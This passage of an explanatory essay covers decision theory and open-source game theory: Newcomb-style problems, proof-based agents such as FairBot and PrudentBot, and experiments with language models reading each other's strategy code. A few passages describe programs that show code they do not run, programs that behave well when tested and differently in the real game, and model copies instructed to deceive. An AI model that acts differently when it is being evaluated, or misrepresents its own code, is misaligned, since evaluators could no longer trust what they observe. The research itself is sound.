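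Wells tries to make the comparison fair by giving everyone the same opportunities. In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay, and sets a light:

- If the box contains the check and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
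- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent that looks would calculate these values:

| The light is | Paying $3,000 for the box | Taking the box for free |
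|---|---|---|
| on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent that looks will therefore pay $3,000 for a box it could have taken for free, because paying is evidence of better contents. It would lose $2,000 on average. If it foresees this, it pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

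The coin gave both agents the same chance of a check, so the predictor doesn't explain the EDT agent's losses. The EDT agent loses money for much the same reason as the CDT buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday, since each agent pays to prevent a choice it would otherwise make later.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case in which an EDT agent pays even though this doesn't protect it from any later choice. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to torture John. He sees a light in each of two rounds, and they erase his memory after the first round. The light is 90% likely to be red if he faces torture and 90% likely to be green if he doesn't. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red. He is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

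If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the light he is seeing might be one he rigged, so it is weaker evidence of torture and the chance seems lower. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying can't change how the coin landed, while CDT and FDT agents don't pay. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and end up poorer, so an evidentialist can't defend paying by appealing to average winnings. The calculation depends on a disputed view about what John learns from a red light when he doesn't know which round he is in.

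Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the dispute about winnings is about whether to test acts or theories. If we test acts, we hold the contents of the boxes fixed and change only what people take, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we test theories, as Sjölander's policy-maker does, we let the predictor respond to them, and one-boxers do better. EDT still isn't the best theory by this measure, because it succeeds with opaque boxes but not with transparent ones. Greene favours theories that recommend one-boxing in both versions.

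In Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer, both tests count against the purchases CDT agents make. If the seller is 75% accurate, buyers lose an average of $0.25. If they had declined and the contents of the boxes had stayed the same, they would have lost nothing. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that one-boxing would have left them $1,000 poorer, but these buyers can't say that declining would have left them poorer on average. They can say only that buying the other box would have been better than declining, with an average profit of at least $1.25. But they could have made that profit only by switching boxes without the seller predicting it.

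## What happens when agents and predictors can read each other's source code?

A predictor can predict a deterministic program by running it, even if Neal was right to doubt that anyone could predict a person who kept changing their mind. When Newcomb's problem is written as a program, nobody has to stipulate that the predictor is accurate.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The whole problem fits in a few lines:

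```
def universe():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == "one box" else 0
    if agent() == "one box":
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

This program calls the agent twice, first to predict its choice and then to get the choice itself. The agent is deterministic and receives no input, so both calls return the same answer and the prediction is always right. The predictor also can't break the rule for filling box B, because that rule is part of the program.

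The LessWrong user cousin_it (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that takes one box here, based on an idea worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The agent has the source code of the universe and of itself. It reasons in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. By asking about a program that searches for a particular proof, the agent can find out whether the proof exists. It then follows three rules:

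1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some option, take that option immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each option, find a proof of a statement of the form "if I take this option, I get this much".
3. Take the option with the highest proven payoff.

The argument that this agent takes one box goes as follows:

1. The system can prove "if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000" and "if the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,000". Both follow from the universe's code, since the two calls must return the same answer.
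2. Suppose the system also proved that one-boxing pays some other amount, such as $42. One-boxing can't pay both amounts, so the system would also prove that the agent doesn't one-box.
3. By its first rule, the agent would then one-box, so the system would have proved something false.
4. If the system proves only true statements, which logicians call being sound, it therefore proves no other payoff for one-boxing. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing.
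5. The agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

The agent gets FDT's answer using only the fact that the same code runs in both places, without any theory of which things depend on its decision. A CDT agent would take both boxes, because it would hold the result of the first call fixed while it considered different results for the second.

We can predict that the agent one-boxes because we assume its formal system is sound. The system can't prove its own soundness, so it can't prove which option the agent will take. The agent therefore can't rule out either option, even though its choice is fully determined.

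### What the chicken rule prevents

Nesov calls the first rule the chicken rule. He had a program use this diagonal step against itself to block misleading proofs, such as a proof of "if I take one box, I get nothing". Such a proof contains no mistake, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help.

Earlier versions of the agent searched only for proofs up to a certain length. cousin_it objects that this limit is arbitrary and can't be derived from the problem. But an agent that searches without a limit, and stops at the first payoff it finds for each option, may find a misleading proof before the useful one. The oracle lets the agent check every proof before it acts, so the search doesn't need a limit.

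Readers of the post suggested other ways to block misleading proofs. One was to ignore a statement "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false. cousin_it replied that someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the agent's choice would depend on irrelevant details of how the system writes proofs.

Another reader suggested that the agent should imagine a tiny probability p that a program choosing at random replaces it. One-boxing would then always have some chance of happening, so the agent could ask what usually follows from it. But the answer depends on whether the two calls are replaced together. If the agent would otherwise two-box and the same random choice replaces both calls, the box is always full when the agent one-boxes. If each call is replaced independently, one-boxing in the second call is no evidence about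 the first, so the probability that the box is full is only p/2. cousin_it objected that the suggestion works only if the random choices are correlated, which is unrealistic for two separate players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The chicken rule doesn't help an agent that can't prove a payoff for every option. A comment on the post distinguishes "fair" problems, where the useful proofs are easy to find, from "unfair" ones, for which the approach has no good answer. One of its examples of an unfair problem is "agent simulates predictor."

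### When the agent has more computing power than the predictor

Suppose the predictor can't run the agent's code to the end, so it searches all proofs up to a certain length and fills box B only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent has the predictor's code and a much faster computer, so it can repeat the search and learn the prediction before it chooses.

| The forecast the agent works out | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The agent takes | Was the forecast right? |
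|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | both boxes | no |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | both boxes | yes |

Whatever forecast the agent finds, it can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor's proofs are sound, the predictor can't have proved that this agent one-boxes, so box B is empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with too little computing power to work out the forecast, and whose one-boxing the predictor could prove, would have got $1 million.

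Calculating the forecast has the same effect as looking into a transparent box. A UDT agent one-boxes when the boxes are transparent because it evaluates policies as if it had not yet looked, but an agent that can calculate the forecast may know it before observing anything. UDT can recommend one-boxing here only if it also requires the agent to set aside some of what it has calculated, as in the version of counterfactual mugging that used a digit of pi.

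LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several posts on the problem, including Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. With policy selection, the agent spends a little computing time choosing a policy and the rest carrying it out. Before it knows the forecast, "take one box whatever I find out later" looks like the best policy, and the predictor can verify such a policy with a short proof. It is hard to decide when to choose, because early on the agent may not understand that it is dealing with a predictor, but if it waits too long it will already know the forecast.

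Other attempts give the agent a stronger oracle. *Agent Simulates Predictor*, on the AI Alignment Forum, lists a post by the user orthonormal that uses second-level oracles, which can answer questions about programs that have ordinary halting oracles. With these, an agent can know more than its predictor even when both have oracles.

Yudkowsky and Soares would count the problem as fair, because the agent loses the million for what it would do with the forecast. One could also object that the problem unfairly punishes agents for being intelligent, but the predictor would fill the box for a powerful agent whose code made it work out the forecast and take one box regardless.

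### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code, each program is both an agent and a predictor. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

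With these numbers, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3.

The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. It can reproduce its own text for the comparison using a standard technique called quining. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They credit the idea to Howard and McAfee, and say that Moshe Tennenholtz later rediscovered it.

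In 2004 Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Two CliqueBots are an example, because each player gets 2, and a player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 0. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

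A CDT agent choosing which program to submit can have a causal reason to pick CliqueBot, because the opponent's program will read the submitted code and respond to it. Similarly, a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the prediction.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against a program whose code differs from its own only by an extra space or a renamed variable. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A list of approved opponents would help a little, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs to include.

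### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proofs are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if □P, then P", it can also prove P. Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

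1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A implies B. By the same reasoning, □B implies A.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
5. The system can prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and they both cooperate.

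Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose the system can prove "if □P, then P". Using Gödel's methods, we can write a sentence L equivalent to "if □L, then P". If L has a proof, the system can prove that L has one, and can combine these two facts to prove P. So □L implies □P, which implies P. But "if □L, then P" is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

Löb's theorem also shows how misleading proofs can arise. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem starts by looking for a proof that "if I take one box, I get nothing, and if I take both, I get $1,000". If it finds a proof, it takes both boxes. The first half of the statement is then true because the agent doesn't take one box, and the second half because box B is empty. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it has a proof. The chicken rule breaks this argument, because a proof of the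 statement would make the agent take one box.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different formal systems. It can also work with a limit on proof length, if the limit is high enough. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied a version with such a limit, called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

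FairBot's opposite, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though the program seems more trusting than FairBot, because each finds a proof that the other will defect. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this as an open problem. In Duclaux and colleagues' formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected. But DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so both searches must fail, which leads DupocBot to defect and CupodBot to cooperate.

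### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent will defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates doesn't meet the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

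The second test needs a stronger formal system than the first. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it can't prove that the program will cooperate. To verify that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system could prove anything, so this requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an extra axiom for the second test. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both tests, it couldn't cooperate with itself.

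The payoffs to each program are as follows:

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a copy of itself | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program in each column, but that doesn't make it the best possible program. Someone could write an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators, and FairBot would do better against it than PrudentBot. For any program, one can write another that recognises it and defects against it.

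### Simulation that stops at random

A program could avoid proofs by simulating its opponent and copying the opponent's move. But two programs that both did this would never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response.

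When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last, so the chain has 1/ε levels on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The innermost program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on, until both real programs cooperate.

An opponent might try to take advantage of the programs' occasional blind cooperation. Suppose it cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs above, the opponent gets an average of

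3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

If ε is below two thirds, this rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. Oesterheld's program isn't quite as safe as FairBot, because it loses an average of ε against a program that always defects. The calculation assumes that the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

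### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

All of these programs rely on the opponent running the code it shows them. If a player showed CliqueBot's code but ran a program that always defects, an opponent running CliqueBot would cooperate and get −1.

Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. They prove that if neither player chooses its program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection, because a player who secretly switches from cooperation to defection doesn't change the opponent's response and always gets a higher payoff.

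Source code can replace a track record as evidence of what a program would do, but it doesn't show that a player will run that program. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor needs evidence that the agent will run the displayed code, and the agent needs evidence that the predictor will follow the displayed rule for filling box B. The players could give their programs to a referee who shows each program the other's code and then runs both, but they would then have to trust the referee instead of each other.

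The predictor must also know what input the agent will receive. Suppose the agent's code checks a clock and takes one box only before noon. A predictor that has read the code still can't forecast the choice unless it knows when the agent will choose. If the code uses a secret number instead of a clock, the predictor needs to know the number. Testing the program has a similar weakness. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a program that can distinguish a test from the real game can behave well in the test and differently in the game.

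### Can a reader analyse the code in time?

Even complete and genuine code may take too long to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Any proof it found would therefore be a proof of something false. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, AntiBot finds no such proof and defects. This argument assumes soundness, and any proof within the system that AntiBot defects would have to be longer than AntiBot's limit.

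A program may be unable to prove, within its own limit, that another program's search will fail. For example, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, and uses a proof search to check whether its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot would cooperate with this program if DupocBot could prove that the search fails. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

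Real programs are also hard to analyse for more ordinary reasons. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which people submitted arbitrary programs that could read each other's code. Attempts at analysis went so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Partial information about the opponent may still be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight fixed programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. Programs that earned more became more common. Each program received a signal about which opponent it faced, and the researchers varied how much of the program's uncertainty the signal removed. They also varied how confident a program had to be, before cooperating, that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

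| Confidence needed to cooperate | Share of uncertainty the signal must remove for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

These figures are for signals based on how the programs behave. The first figure was 7% for signals based on how similar their code looks. No equilibrium was fully cooperative below each threshold, and every simulated population ended up cooperating above it. But the researchers chose the eight programs, and two of the match-ups depend on the unsolved problem in logic. When they assumed the opposite answer, they still found full cooperation with sufficiently informative signals, but no single threshold.

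### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can often roughly predict what a program will do without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this using 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model had to read each program and predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% when they also scrambled all other names in the code. Models did worse with programs that made random choices.

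That is far above the accuracy an EDT agent needs with Newcomb's payoffs, if it holds for both kinds of program. But nobody wrote these programs to deceive the models, and the question was about one very simple opponent.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran ten matches for each pairing, and each match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies wrote a program that could read the other's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each copy saw its opponent's last program and the results so far.

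Models that avoided deception lost a little money to the other two kinds. The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate which kind would spread in a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of non-deceptive models and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the models that only maximised their payoff took over.

The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied more on the opponent's earlier moves. This makes it hard to tell how much visible code contributed to cooperation, because players can cooperate in a repeated game without it. The experiment varied the models' instructions but not whether they could read each other's programs.

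In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model read another player's code. The model wrote a program in response, then revised it using the game's results and tests of whether the code ran properly. The researchers report success in coordination games and in a task where players gather food together. Players gain from working together in these tasks, so the results show that a model can adapt to code it reads, but not that it can safely trust a player with a reason to cheat.

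### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced programs with short written strategies. In each round, one player could split 60 units equally with another player or keep them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Each of the tournament's nine strategies faced every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

Mirror, which shares with a player if and only if that player would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models judged the same 81 decisions. One matched the first model's judgments on 79 of them and the other on 78.

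When Mirror meets itself, its rule is as circular as FairBot's, and both sharing and taking are consistent with it. No theorem determines which it does here. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategy. A judge that chose taking could have produced a different ranking. The judge also carried out the strategy it had just read, so no player could display one strategy and follow another.

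The payoffs also favoured cooperation. Glass assumed that extra units are worth less to a player who already has many, so a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by sharing. A strategy could therefore share with five players to get one more player to share with it.

Another strategy, Chivalry, came third. It treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it took from strategies that exploited unconditional sharers. A strategy like PrudentBot would have gained a little in this tournament by exploiting an unconditional sharer, but Chivalry would not have shared with it.

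### When the code is hidden

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples for each decision. The models were given a score for how similar their opponent was to them, but saw no code. Six of them always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%. These six reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

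If the similarity score were the probability that both players make the same choice, an EDT agent with the payoffs above would cooperate when the score was over two thirds. The models' behaviour looks similar, but it is weak evidence that they reason as EDT agents, because the score isn't such a probability and EDT's threshold depends on the payoffs.

A predictor without the source code can also try to reconstruct it from behaviour. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to do this for 75 hidden programs that played five games. Each model watched a program play, could write opponents to test it, and then submitted its own version. The researchers measured how far this version's moves were from the hidden program's in games the model hadn't seen, and compared that distance with the distance for a simple starting program.

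The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap on average, and the weakest closed 34%. Designing test opponents helped some models but barely helped others. The reconstructed code also helped models, especially the weaker ones, write programs to beat the hidden program. But no model closed at least 99% of the gap for more than seven of the 75 programs. A predictor with such a reconstruction could do much better than chance in familiar situations and still be wrong about how the agent would respond to an offer it has never received.
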